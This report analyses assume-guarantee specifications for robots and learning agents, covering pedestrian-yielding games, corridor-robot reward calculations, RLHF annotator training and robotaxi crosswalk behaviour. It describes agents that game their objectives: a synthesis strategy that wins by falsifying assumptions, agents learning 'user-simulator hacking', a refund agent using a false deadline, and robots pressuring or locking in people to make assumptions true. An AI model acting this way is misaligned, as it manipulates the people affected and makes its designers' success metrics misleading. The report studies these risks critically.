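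The assumption is now that the person's next movement will be in U_H(u_R). Suppose the network predicts that someone reaching for the blue bottle will switch to a mug if the robot heads for that bottle too. If the robot does, the set contains mainly movements towards the mug, and carrying on counts as safe in the game. If the robot plans to take something else instead, the person keeps reaching for the bottle, and the set includes that movement. The assumption can come true in both cases, but the robot changes the person's mind only in the first.

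A smaller set can come from better prediction rather than influence. On a scale where the human arm's full range is 20, SLIDE's sets averaged about 8 for each joint, compared with about 12.5 for a network that wasn't given the robot's plan. Most of that difference came from moments when the person wasn't changing objects. Around those changes, the averages were about 13 for SLIDE and 14 for the other network. Much of the benefit of knowing the robot's plan therefore came from better predicting people who were carrying on as before.

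### How SLIDE performed

Pandya and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials with each of five controllers. The simulated person preferred a different type of object from the robot's, and switched if the robot seemed to be going for the same type. A trial counted as incomplete if the robot hadn't reached an object within 15 seconds.

| Controller | How it treats the person | Collisions | Completed | Average time |
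|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoSafety | Takes no precautions | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Safe Set Algorithm | Corrects movements that a hand-tuned rule marks as unsafe | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Robust reach-avoid | Allows for any physically possible movement | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Marginal reach-avoid | Predicts movements without using the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | Predicts movements using the robot's plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

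SLIDE was 24% faster than the next best controller. It collided slightly more often than the other two reach-avoid controllers, but 19 times in 1,000 trials can't be reliably distinguished from 14 or 15. In one example, the controller that allowed for any movement by the person held the arm back until the person was out of the way. SLIDE instead headed straight for the blue bottle, and the person switched to a mug.

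Pandya and colleagues then tested SLIDE with people who didn't respond as the network predicted. A stubborn person, who never changed objects, barely affected the results: collisions occurred in 1.8% of trials, and the average time was 2.0 seconds. In one of these trials, the robot first tried to get the person to switch, then backed off and took a different object. An adversarial person, who always went for the object the robot seemed to be going for, raised collisions to 3.8%. They suggest switching to the worst-case controller when the predictions prove poor.

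The designers wanted this robot to influence people, and training determined when and how it did so. The influence was mild, since the person lost little by taking a mug instead of a bottle. All the people were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rule that determined their willingness to switch. The trials show that a robot can exploit a response model, but not how real people would respond.

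### What has followed since

Later work has tested influence on real people over many encounters. In one experiment by Sagheb and colleagues, including Pandya and Bajcsy, participants drove a simulated car alongside an autonomous one that was rewarded for slowing them down without a collision. It succeeded at first, but over 36 encounters, the 45 online participants became more likely to pass it instead of yielding, and the 10 participants using a steering wheel and pedals made more progress along the road. A policy-change test from a robot's first week may therefore be out of date a few months later.

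Sagheb and colleagues attribute the decline to models that assume people will always respond in the same way, and propose a model in which people's responses change over time. They also found that a robot could keep its influence by being hard to predict. In their experiment, eleven people repeatedly crossed a room where a drone needed to cross their path. One version of the drone always gave way when a person came within a set distance. The other version was rewarded for keeping people uncertain about its aims, so it switched at random between yielding early and yielding late. Over 25 crossings with each version, the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away, because people let it go first more often.

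In another driving study with 20 people, a car using the full model kept slowing people down over 30 encounters on each type of road. Participants rated it less predictable than the alternatives and said they changed their own driving more. In both studies, the designers intended the agent to influence people. An agent that needed people to yield, and that learned from the results, might learn that being unpredictable helps, even if nobody intended it. Sagheb and colleagues warn that robots could have unintended long-term effects on people, as recommender systems already do.

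Hu studies what happens when a robot's predictions are wrong. In one example, a vehicle is unsure whether the person ahead is a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 metres a second, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8. Once the probability of a Segway falls below 20%, the vehicle stops allowing for the higher speed. The safety guarantee then depends on that judgment being correct. In simulation, an adversary learned to move in ways that kept the vehicle unsure. Hu's solution certifies safety only when the vehicle's judgment is likely to be reliable.

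A robot can also influence people to predict them better. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot steers people towards situations in which their next move will show what they want. For example, pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, so a robot helping in the kitchen can't tell which one a person is making until the recipes diverge. The robot in the paper identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did. If a guarantee assumes that the robot knows what a person is trying to do, the robot can help make that assumption true by influencing the person.

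### Pedestrians playing chicken with a vehicle

Some researchers argue that an autonomous vehicle has to put pressure on people. If it always stops for pedestrians, they learn they can step in front of it, and in a busy place it may never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) test a proposed solution called Sequential Chicken, in which the vehicle usually yields but sometimes doesn't.

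The model divides the paths of the vehicle and the pedestrian into boxes that lead to the point where they cross. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move slowly, by one box, or fast, by two. If the vehicle is y boxes from the crossing point at turn t and the pedestrian is x boxes away, their choices lead to one of four new games:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
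| **Vehicle slow** | v(y−1, x−1, t+1) | v(y−1, x−2, t+1) |
| **Vehicle fast** | v(y−2, x−1, t+1) | v(y−2, x−2, t+1) |

Each entry v is a pair of values, one for each player. The model calculates the value of the current game from these four entries by finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. It does this recursively until one player gets through or both reach the crossing point together. All values are in seconds, so the penalty for a crash is the time a player would give up to avoid one.

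A one-turn version of the game shows why the vehicle must sometimes refuse to yield. Suppose that a pedestrian loses one second by slowing down, and that a crash is as bad as losing 100 seconds. If the vehicle always yields, the pedestrian should always go first. If it drives on with probability q, a pedestrian who goes first loses the equivalent of 100q seconds on average, so going first stops being worthwhile once q is above 1%. The threat is credible because the vehicle does sometimes drive on. In the full game, two players who both slow down are still in conflict one box later. Their chance of yielding on each turn therefore rises towards a half as they get closer, and there is always some chance that neither has yielded.

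A vehicle can threaten people with discomfort instead of a collision, since people dislike one coming very close to them. Soni and Fox suggest that this discomfort could serve as a smaller penalty that the vehicle imposes more often. Their model uses the same penalty for collisions and near misses, since being in the same box may mean either. Both count as pressure in this report, and the designers chose to use it.

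Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a real one-passenger vehicle. Every half second, the vehicle checked whether it and the pedestrian were on course to meet. If they were, it used the model to choose its speed, with a crash penalty of 100 seconds. They were on course to meet in 572 of the 5,773 recorded moments, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of those. To keep the outcomes close, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian went first and further away after one didn't, so the 57% isn't a natural rate.

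Pedestrians became more likely to yield as they approached the crossing point, much as the model predicts. Within the last metre they yielded more often than it predicts, though few got that far without one side giving way. The model best fitted their behaviour when a crash was set to be only as bad as a 3-second delay. Nobody would accept being hit by a car to save 3 seconds, so this figure probably reflects the conditions of the experiment and people's dislike of a near miss.

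Those conditions were necessarily artificial. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres a second, and participants had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to roughly a third of normal walking speed or less. They also knew that a safety passenger could stop the vehicle. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the vehicle hit nobody. The participants involved in those stops said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive otherwise.

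The vehicle's response model assumed a crash cost of 100 seconds, but the pedestrians' behaviour implied a cost of 3, so the model greatly overstated how much they minded a conflict. Soni and Fox suggest that future controllers could adapt to the figure inferred from people's behaviour. In the single-turn game, a pedestrian with a crash cost of 3 seconds gives way only if the vehicle drives on at least a third of the time, compared with 1% of the time for a crash cost of 100 seconds. A more accurate response model could therefore lead the vehicle to threaten people far more often.

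The experiment also had no comparison with a vehicle that always yields. People's behaviour around a vehicle that sometimes drives on fit the model, but without that comparison we can't tell how much of their yielding was due to the threat. Some might have let a slow, unfamiliar machine go first anyway. Researchers would have to run the same crossings with both policies to find out.

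## Calculating whether the objective rewards steering

A robot that can frighten people out of its lane gains from doing so only if its objective rewards the result. The designers of the corridor robot might have it maximise the chance that A → G is true, that A and G are both true, or that G is true. These objectives sound alike but can reward very different behaviour. Designers with a response model can calculate which behaviour each objective favours.

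The calculation would be unnecessary if the robot had no effect on A. Wiltsche says the usual view is that a controller can't influence its environment, so it can't stop the environment from violating the assumptions. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) still defines a valid implementation as one that satisfies A → G. In its example, an emergency-braking system assumes that the road ahead keeps becoming clear again, and guarantees that the car keeps getting to move. The example treats the distance to the obstacle purely as an input to the system, but if the obstacle is a pedestrian, a car can clear the road by driving at them.

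### Four goals and three sets of payoffs

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a system whose guarantee depends on an assumption:

- **Be Correct!** Achieve G whenever A holds.
- **Don't be Lazy!** Achieve G as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when A fails. If an air traffic system assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once, one plane too many is no excuse for ignoring them all.
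- **Never Give Up!** If the system can't guarantee G against every possible behaviour, it should still try. The same system might cope with far more planes, provided they don't all signal an emergency together.
- **Cooperate!** If possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil A.

They found that none of the methods they reviewed met all four. To compare methods, they give each outcome a payoff. The table below shows their payoffs for plain implication, for methods that put the guarantee first, and for cooperation.

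| Outcome | Plain implication | Guarantee first | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds, G achieved | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A fails, G achieved | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A holds, G not achieved | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A fails, G not achieved | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under plain implication, the coach who injures a player scores as much as the coach who wins. So does the system that never answers a request. A requirement that the guarantee G outlast the assumption A, like Abadi and Lamport's, rules out that system if it must answer each request at the next step. But Bloem and colleagues point out that the requirement doesn't work if the system only has to answer "eventually", because then there is no moment at which the guarantee has already failed.

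Synthesis programs do produce such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot in a maze of six cells. It has to keep visiting two of the corners, assuming that a second robot will keep visiting the other two. A program called slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot moves into one of the second robot's corners and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer visit both of its corners, so the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied, though no designer asked for this. *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* (2025) calls winning by falsifying the assumptions a "well-known problem".

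### Four policies for the corridor robot

The figures in this example are invented. The robot now works in a busier corridor, where people keep clear on only 80 runs in 100 when it waits for them. It could instead inform them with the light on the floor, pressure them by sounding its horn and speeding up suddenly, or falsify A by blocking a doorway to provoke them into entering the lane.

| | Waiting | Informing | Pressuring | Provoking |
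|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| P(G given A) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| P(G given not A) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If people keep clear, the delivery almost always succeeds under any policy. If somebody steps in, a waiting robot still succeeds 60% of the time. The pressuring robot does a little worse because it moves faster, and the provoking robot rarely gets through the crowd.

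The chance of G under the waiting policy is 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.912. The other results are calculated the same way. The last two rows are averages of the payoffs in the earlier table, with the guarantee-first payoffs halved to put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Objective | Waiting | Informing | Pressuring | Provoking | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A → G) | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.9995 | Provoking |
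| P(A and G) | 0.792 | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.050 | Pressuring |
| P(G) | 0.912 | 0.951 | 0.980 | 0.145 | Pressuring |
| Guarantee first | 0.952 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.572 | Pressuring |
| Cooperation | 0.884 | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.121 | Pressuring |

Plain implication favours the provoking robot, although it achieves G on only about one run in seven. The hospital would soon notice that medicines were arriving late, and the obvious fix is to reward successful deliveries. Every objective in the table that does so favours sounding the horn.

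Bloem and colleagues say their payoffs only rank the outcomes, so averaging them is an illustration, not something they propose. For cooperation, though, the ranking is enough, because with these probabilities pressuring has the higher average for any payoffs between 0 and 1 that keep the same order. With the guarantee-first payoffs, pressuring has the higher average unless a run with neither A nor G is worth almost as much as a successful delivery.

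The result depends on the invented probabilities. If the faster robot bumped into more people who were keeping clear, so that its P(G given A) fell below 0.96, informing would have the higher P(G). The margin between informing and pressuring is also small, about 3 successful deliveries in 100. A hospital that considered the disturbance from each noisy run more than 3% as bad as a failed delivery would prefer the light on the floor. But none of these objectives includes that disturbance. If the horn startles a patient, who then keeps out of the lane, the objectives record only that A held on that run.

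### How much each objective pays for making A true

The same calculation works for any agent. Write p for P(A), g₁ for P(G given A) and g₀ for P(G given not A). Then:

P(A → G) = 1 − p(1 − g₁)

P(A and G) = p × g₁

P(G) = g₀ + p(g₁ − g₀)

Cooperation = 0.75 × P(G) + 0.25 × p

Under plain implication, the score falls as A becomes more likely, because the specification can be violated only when A holds. The exception is when G holds whenever A does, so that g₁ is 1, which is what a formal proof of A → G establishes. Every policy covered by the proof scores exactly 1, so the synthesis program can choose among them by other criteria, such as the size of the resulting circuit.

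If the objective is A and G together, each percentage point added to P(A) raises the objective by g₁ points, or nearly a full point in the corridor. If the objective is G alone, the increase is g₁ − g₀, which is 0.39 of a point for the waiting robot. That difference is zero only if the agent does equally well whether or not A holds, and in that case the designers didn't need the assumption. An objective that rewards G therefore also rewards making A true to the extent that G depends on A, so the agent has less to gain from steering people if it copes well when they don't behave as assumed.

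The cooperative payoffs add a direct reward for A. The agent gets a quarter of the score if people behave as assumed, even if the medicine never arrives. The exact share comes from the paper's illustrative numbers, but under any numbers with the same ranking, an agent gains from making A true when G would have been achieved anyway.

An agent has less to gain from steering people when its guarantee rests on a weaker assumption, because people satisfy that assumption more often on their own. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) discusses a system that must eventually grant every request but must not grant one immediately after a cancel signal. If the environment cancels forever, the system can't succeed. The designers could assume that nobody ever cancels, but the resulting system would ignore the signal. The weaker assumption that cancelling eventually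 stops after each request is enough. Suppose the signal is a button in front of a customer. Under the stronger assumption, the agent benefits whenever it dissuades a customer from pressing the button, whereas under the weaker one it benefits only if the customer would otherwise have held the button down indefinitely.

### Counting only the runs where A holds

To avoid rewarding the robot for making A true, designers might maximise P(G given A), which measures how well the robot performs when people behave as assumed. In the corridor, this is 0.99 under every policy, so the robot gains nothing by using the horn.

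However, this objective excludes every run on which A fails, and the agent may be able to choose which runs those are. Suppose half the deliveries go to a nearby ward, where the robot always succeeds if people keep clear. The other half go to a distant ward, where it succeeds 98% of the time if they do. A robot that waits on every run scores 0.99. If it instead provokes people whenever it heads for the distant ward, A fails on most of those runs, so they are excluded. Its score rises to 0.999, while the share of all deliveries that succeed falls from 91% to 53%.

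Under the standard mathematics, a policy can achieve the highest conditional probability even if the condition, A, holds on only one run in a million. *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (2022) defines the maximum conditional probability over all policies that give the condition any chance above zero. (A Markov decision process is a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities.) Designers who use this measure need to report P(A) and P(G) alongside it, and to check whether the agent can influence which runs satisfy A.

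### Remedies for falsifying

Majumdar and colleagues add a condition to the usual specification. At every point in a run, the environment must still be able to do what the assumption requires it to keep doing. In the maze, their algorithm then produces the strategy a designer would want, in which the first robot waits for the second to pass and both keep reaching their corners. In the worst case, computing this strategy takes at most a constant factor longer than standard synthesis.

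*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) restricts the assumption itself, requiring that the environment be able to fulfil it whatever the agent does.

Both remedies deal with agents that make A fail, but neither stops an agent from making A true. Someone frightened by a horn can stay out of the lane, and so can someone behind a locked door. Majumdar and colleagues want the system to restrict its environment only where the guarantees require it. That limit is sensible for two robots in a maze, but in the corridor, a guarantee of delivery within five minutes could require the restriction.

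### When the agent can force both A and G

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranks systems by what they can enforce and what they at least keep possible. Of the 128 possible combinations of these properties, 15 are logically distinct. The highest-ranked system enforces both the assumptions (A) and the guarantees (G), and the paper calls it "most beneficial" because it doesn't need to rely on the environment. Below it is a system that achieves G if A holds and always leaves the environment a chance to fulfil A.

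The waiting robot belongs on the lower of these levels. The robot that locks the ward doors belongs at the top, provided it always completes the delivery after locking them.

The top level is appealing because a strategy that forces both A and G also achieves G without assuming A. The short proof uses the standard definition, given by Aminof and colleagues, that a strategy realizes a property if the property holds whatever strategy the environment uses.

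1. Suppose the agent's strategy realizes "A and G".
2. Choose any strategy for the environment. The resulting run satisfies both A and G, so it satisfies G.
3. Nothing in step 2 depended on which strategy the environment used. The agent's strategy therefore realizes G.

The same holds if a strategy realizes both A → G and A, since together they imply G. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer use this rule to remove duplicate levels from their ranking.

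The proof changes A from an assumption about people into something the agent brings about on the way to G. Because the staff are locked in, the hospital could truthfully say that its robot delivers on time however people choose to behave. An engineer would normally regard this as a stronger guarantee than one with conditions attached. But the model has no term for the harm to the staff, so the proof leaves it out.

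The result covers only an agent that can force A. A horn still leaves people able to step out, and on 2 runs in 100 they do. A similar relationship holds for probabilities, though:

P(A and G) = P(A) + P(A → G) − 1

For the pressuring robot, this is 0.980 + 0.990 − 1 = 0.970. As an agent brings the probability of A closer to 1, its conditional guarantee gets closer to an unconditional one.

The ranking can even favour steering that G doesn't need. In one of the paper's examples, an IT company promises a customer that whenever her computer breaks, it will eventually either deliver a new one or repair the old one and bring free printing supplies. One of its assumptions is that any traffic blockade on the way will eventually clear. The worst correct behaviour is for the company to block the road itself and do nothing. The best one in the example is to keep delivering new computers and leave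 the traffic alone. It misses the top level only because the company can't make the traffic clear. If the company could tow away every car on the road, doing so would rank higher still, although the customer would get her new computer either way.

The method also moves a system up the ranking during a run whenever it can. A robot that begins by waiting would therefore start locking doors once it came within range of the controls, if locking them let it guarantee both A and G from then on.

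### Cooperation when the environment is a person

Bloem and colleagues base the goal of cooperation on a "good neighbor assumption", under which each component of a system violates another's assumptions only if it has to. This assumption fits the braking example by Narter and colleagues, where the vehicle assumes that it will repeatedly receive commands to move and the supervising software guarantees that it will send them.

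Some examples in this literature involve people. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer describe a flight stabilisation system that reduces jitter by adding small forces to those chosen by the pilot. It can work only if the pilot's inputs are reasonably well behaved. They worry that the added forces might provoke the pilot into breaking this assumption. But a system could also enforce the assumption, for instance by making the stick too stiff to move suddenly. The flight would then be smooth, but the pilot would be unable to swerve. The 2014 paper advises designers to be sceptical of assumptions about parts of a system that a human operator carries out, but this advice concerns whether an assumption is true, not how the system might make it true.

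A more recent approach openly relies on people's cooperation. Kupferman and Leshkowitz (2025), in *Synthesis with Guided Environments*, let a system give its environment instructions that depend on things the system can't see. Their example is a clinic that tells patients to go to the first floor for a vaccine and the second for the pharmacy. The patients don't have to say why they have come, which protects their privacy. The system has to satisfy its specification only if people follow its instructions. Kupferman and Leshkowitz compare this to a film recommender, which isn't to blame if someone ignores its advice and sees a bad film.

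The clinic's sign is a clear case of informing, since a patient who ignores it loses only the directions. Kupferman and Leshkowitz justify relying on people by saying that the outcome is often in their interest too, and they accept that some environments can't be trusted to follow instructions. In this report's terms, the assumption is that people comply. An objective that counted only the runs where people complied would not reward compliance itself. If the clinic instead rewarded the system for each patient who reached the right floor, the system would gain from making the instructions harder to ignore.

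### When the agent learns from rewarded runs

A synthesis program that plans for worst-case behaviour gains nothing from the horn, because the horn doesn't force anyone to move. An agent that learns from rewards can still benefit if the horn clears the lane on most runs, because it learns from what people usually do.

The designers also don't have to supply a response model. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024), the agent starts without knowing how its surroundings behave. It builds a model by exploring and uses it to find policies whose chance of satisfying a temporal logic specification approaches the highest possible. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a reward for which the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest chance of satisfying the specification. The proof requires a finite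 number of states and actions. Where it applies, the agent learns to maximise the probabilities calculated for the corridor, and the choice of A → G, G, or A and G as the specification determines which row of the table it maximises.

Suppose the robot uses its horn on a fraction θ of its runs and waits on the rest. If the hospital rewards G, the average reward is

0.912 + 0.068θ

so the robot gains by using the horn more often, until it uses it on every run. If the hospital rewards A → G, the average reward is 0.992 − 0.002θ, and the robot slightly prefers to wait. It would do better still by provoking people, but only by 0.0075 a run.

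The size of these differences affects how quickly an agent is likely to discover them. A test at the 5% significance level needs about 1,200 runs under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting from A → G that provoking beats waiting, but only about 170 to have the same chance of detecting from G that the horn beats waiting. A learning agent doesn't run significance tests, but it faces the same noise, so in this example the reward for steering is much easier to find than the reward for falsifying.

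In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each part of a larger system learns its own policy under an assume-guarantee contract about its neighbours, and the method gives a lower bound on the chance that the whole system meets its specification. This suits a network of machines whose parts are all learning to keep their contracts. Hospital visitors have no such training, so a robot that learned under a contract about them would have to rely on whatever they happened to do, or on what it could get them to do.

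The refund contract for the scratched headphones, which assumes that the customer eventually confirms, has the same weaknesses. If the shop rewarded the implication alone, an agent could earn the full reward by annoying customers until they left without confirming. If the shop rewarded confirmed refunds, the agent would gain from any wording that got more customers to confirm, including the false one-minute deadline.

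Developers often train such agents with a language model playing the customer, and there is evidence that agents learn to exploit these simulated customers. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares agents trained with two versions of the same simulated user, one highly predictable and one more varied in its replies. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards and learned faster. But when a different language model played the user, the agent's real ability at the task turned out to have declined. The paper calls this "user-simulator hacking". Nobody had designed the agent to do it. The agent had exploited the quirks of one language model, so the result doesn't show that it would have found the weaknesses of human customers.

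Tests with simulated customers may also fail to reveal a tendency to steer. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that in common tests of service agents, the simulated user holds the full task from the start. A false deadline has little effect on a user who already knows what they want, and much more on a real customer who can't decide between the $20 and a full refund. An agent that keeps learning from real conversations will meet many such undecided customers, and each one who says yes will count as a success.

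## Deciding which influence on people to allow

Whoever writes the specification has to decide which kinds of influence on people are acceptable. The simplest rule would forbid all influence, but no robot could obey it, because people react even to a machine that merely drives past. The rule would also forbid the corridor robot's light on the floor along with its horn. If it applied to designers too, the hospital couldn't train its porters or put up a sign.

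Designers have had to decide for themselves which influence on people to allow. They have trained annotators to suit a learning algorithm, asked pedestrians to behave better around self-driving cars, and built cars that make their drivers pay attention. People chose these methods, and some of them had to defend their choice in public. An agent that discovered the same methods through trial and error would not have to defend them, so its designers need to decide in advance which methods are justified.

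### Training annotators to fit an algorithm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way to teach an agent what people want. Annotators compare pairs of behaviours and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm then looks for a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, that would explain their choices. This requires a preference model, an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. If people choose in some other way, the algorithm may learn the wrong reward function. The preference model is an assumption A about people, and the corresponding guarantee G is that the learned reward function produces the behaviour they want.

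In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the annotators to fit the model, rather than improve the model, which is the usual response to a poor fit. Their participants judged short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid of streets. In a simple version of the game, the vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

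The partial return model assumes that people compare the points each path has earned so far. The regret model assumes that they compare how far each path falls short of the best the vehicle could have done. When nothing in the game is left to chance, the regret of a path is

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the most points the vehicle can still earn from a given position. Each model turns the difference between two paths into a probability:

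Partial return model: P(first path preferred) = logistic(partial return of first − partial return of second)

Regret model: P(first path preferred) = logistic(regret of second − regret of first)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), gives a half when the paths are equal and approaches 1 as the first path's advantage grows.

The two models can make very different predictions. Suppose one path collects two coins in three moves but ends eight moves from the destination. It has earned −1 point and, with no coins left, can still earn 42. A second path collects nothing in three moves but ends two moves from the destination, so it has earned −3 points and can still earn 48. The partial return model gives the first path an 88% chance of being preferred. The regret model gives it a 2% chance, because the first path leads to a total of 41 points at best and the second leads to 45.

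Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of bringing people closer to one model or the other:

- **Displaying the figure.** Participants saw each path's partial return or regret on the screen, with no instruction to use it. Designers can do this only if they already know the reward function, so it served as a proof of concept.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing by it, and received feedback on their answers.
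- **Rewording the question.** "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

The table shows the share of choices that each model predicted correctly, first for a control group and then for the people influenced towards that model. The second row comes from a follow-up in which participants trained on the delivery game and then judged paths in a different game.

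| Intervention | People per group | Partial return model | Regret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the figure and training them each worked for both models, partial return and regret. Rewording the question had a clear effect only for partial return. Training in regret did not carry over to a new game, which the researchers attributed to mental fatigue.

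In another follow-up, the researchers added chance to the game and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant this to encourage a third model, based on expected outcomes, but the only significant shift was towards the regret model. Evidently, designers can influence people by rewording a question without knowing which way the answers will shift.

Apart from those who saw the figures, the groups were very small. They were also selected, because the researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment for failing checks of understanding or attention.

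### Better conformity and worse rewards

The purpose of making people's choices conform to a model was to learn better reward functions. In most of the experiments conformity helped, and a vehicle that followed the rewards learned from influenced participants drove nearly optimally more often. Training in partial return was an exception. Participants' choices fitted the model far better than the control group's did, but the rewards learned from those choices under that model performed comparatively poorly. This result contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the training led to better rewards, and the paper's own summary of results marks it as an effect in the wrong direction.

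Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer an explanation in an appendix. If both paths have three moves, adding two points to every move raises both totals by six, so the partial return model predicts the same choice as before. The algorithm therefore can't tell from such pairs whether a move loses a point or earns one. This matters because if moves earn points, the vehicle does best by driving around forever and never arriving.

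Pairs in which one path ends early can resolve this ambiguity, because their totals cover different numbers of moves. In the training experiment, the researchers drew paths at random, and some of the necessary pairs were missing. The control group's choices also produced poor rewards under the partial return model, which fits this explanation. Results improved for every group when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of a missing kind, so they conclude that the missing pairs were at least part of the cause.

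The training made A hold more often but did not bring G any closer, because G also depended on an assumption about which pairs people saw. A team that tracked only how well its annotators conformed would have counted the training as a success.

### Whether the training changed what people want

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend their approach by saying that the training changes only how people express their underlying reward functions, not the functions themselves. Similarly, a doctor who asks for a pain rating from 0 to 10 imposes an artificial scale without altering the pain.

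Their experiments can't fully test this defence, because the researchers told participants how many points every coin and road surface was worth, so participants' own values weren't involved. An annotator who judges whether a robot treated a patient respectfully isn't given point values, and a rule for answering might well affect what she comes to regard as respectful.

The participants' opinions also count against training people in partial return. They rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, so the people taught partial return were probably often giving answers they didn't believe in. The control groups' choices also fitted regret better than partial return. In this game, designers could have got much of the benefit by assuming the regret model, which already described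 people better.

The researchers reply that no model will ever describe people perfectly, and that a less accurate one may be easier to compute with or need less data. That is a fair reason to retrain annotators, who are paid and know what rule they are following, but a much weaker reason to retrain people who never agreed to take part.

### Asking pedestrians to be "lawful" and "considerate"

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona at night, outside a crosswalk. According to the Los Angeles Times, a preliminary federal report found that the car's sensors had detected her but its software had discounted the data. In the months that followed, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, whose fund had invested in the self-driving company Drive.AI, argued that people should adapt too, and that companies and governments should ask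 people to be "lawful" and "considerate".

Ng pointed out that people had adapted to new forms of transport before. They learned not to stand on railway tracks, and to drive cautiously around school buses because a child might run out. Road markings and lights also make it easier for software to recognise somebody at a crosswalk. He still expected cars to cope with some odd behaviour. He thought many could handle a person on a pogo stick at a crosswalk, but that bouncing along the middle of a highway would be dangerous in any case.

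Maya Pindeus, who ran a company that models pedestrian behaviour, compared such requests to German and Austrian safety campaigns of the 1960s. Pedestrian deaths in Germany fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. Cars, roads and emergency medicine also changed over those decades, so we can't tell from these figures how much the campaigns achieved.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, replied that self-driving cars were supposed to eliminate traffic deaths on the streets as they were. If people could change everyone's behaviour, he wrote, they could do it at once and save the 35,000 who die on American roads each year. Drunk driving is already illegal, and people still do it. Driverless trains, he added, typically run behind glass walls and doors that keep people off the track, so their safety doesn't depend on anyone being considerate.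 He expected cities to fence off self-driving cars rather than accept poor safety.

Fences are more reliable than requests, but they also restrict people, who would lose the use of the street. Brooks was really objecting to building a car that is safe only if people change their behavior, and then counting on them to change it.

Another objection is that companies could use such assumptions to shift blame. Streetsblog USA's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame "Jaywalkers"* accused the industry of shifting responsibility onto the people most at risk. Carmakers had already lobbied for laws against jaywalking in the 1920s, the historian Peter Norton told the Los Angeles Times, largely to head off speed limits and other rules that might hurt sales. Assume-guarantee specifications make it easy to shift responsibility in this way. If a car's specification were "if pedestrians cross lawfully,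 the car does not hit them", Herzberg's death would not have violated it. Ng didn't propose that specification, and Uber and Waymo both said at the time that their cars should handle the world without depending on changes in human behaviour.

### How robotaxis treat pedestrians now

*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the newspaper columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo robotaxis failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Fowler would take one step off the kerb and wait, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*. Waymo said its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, and might not stop if the cars beside them don't. Fowler replied that California law requires a car to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. If he is right, a hesitant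 pedestrian has to walk towards a moving car to make it stop, even though the law already requires it to.

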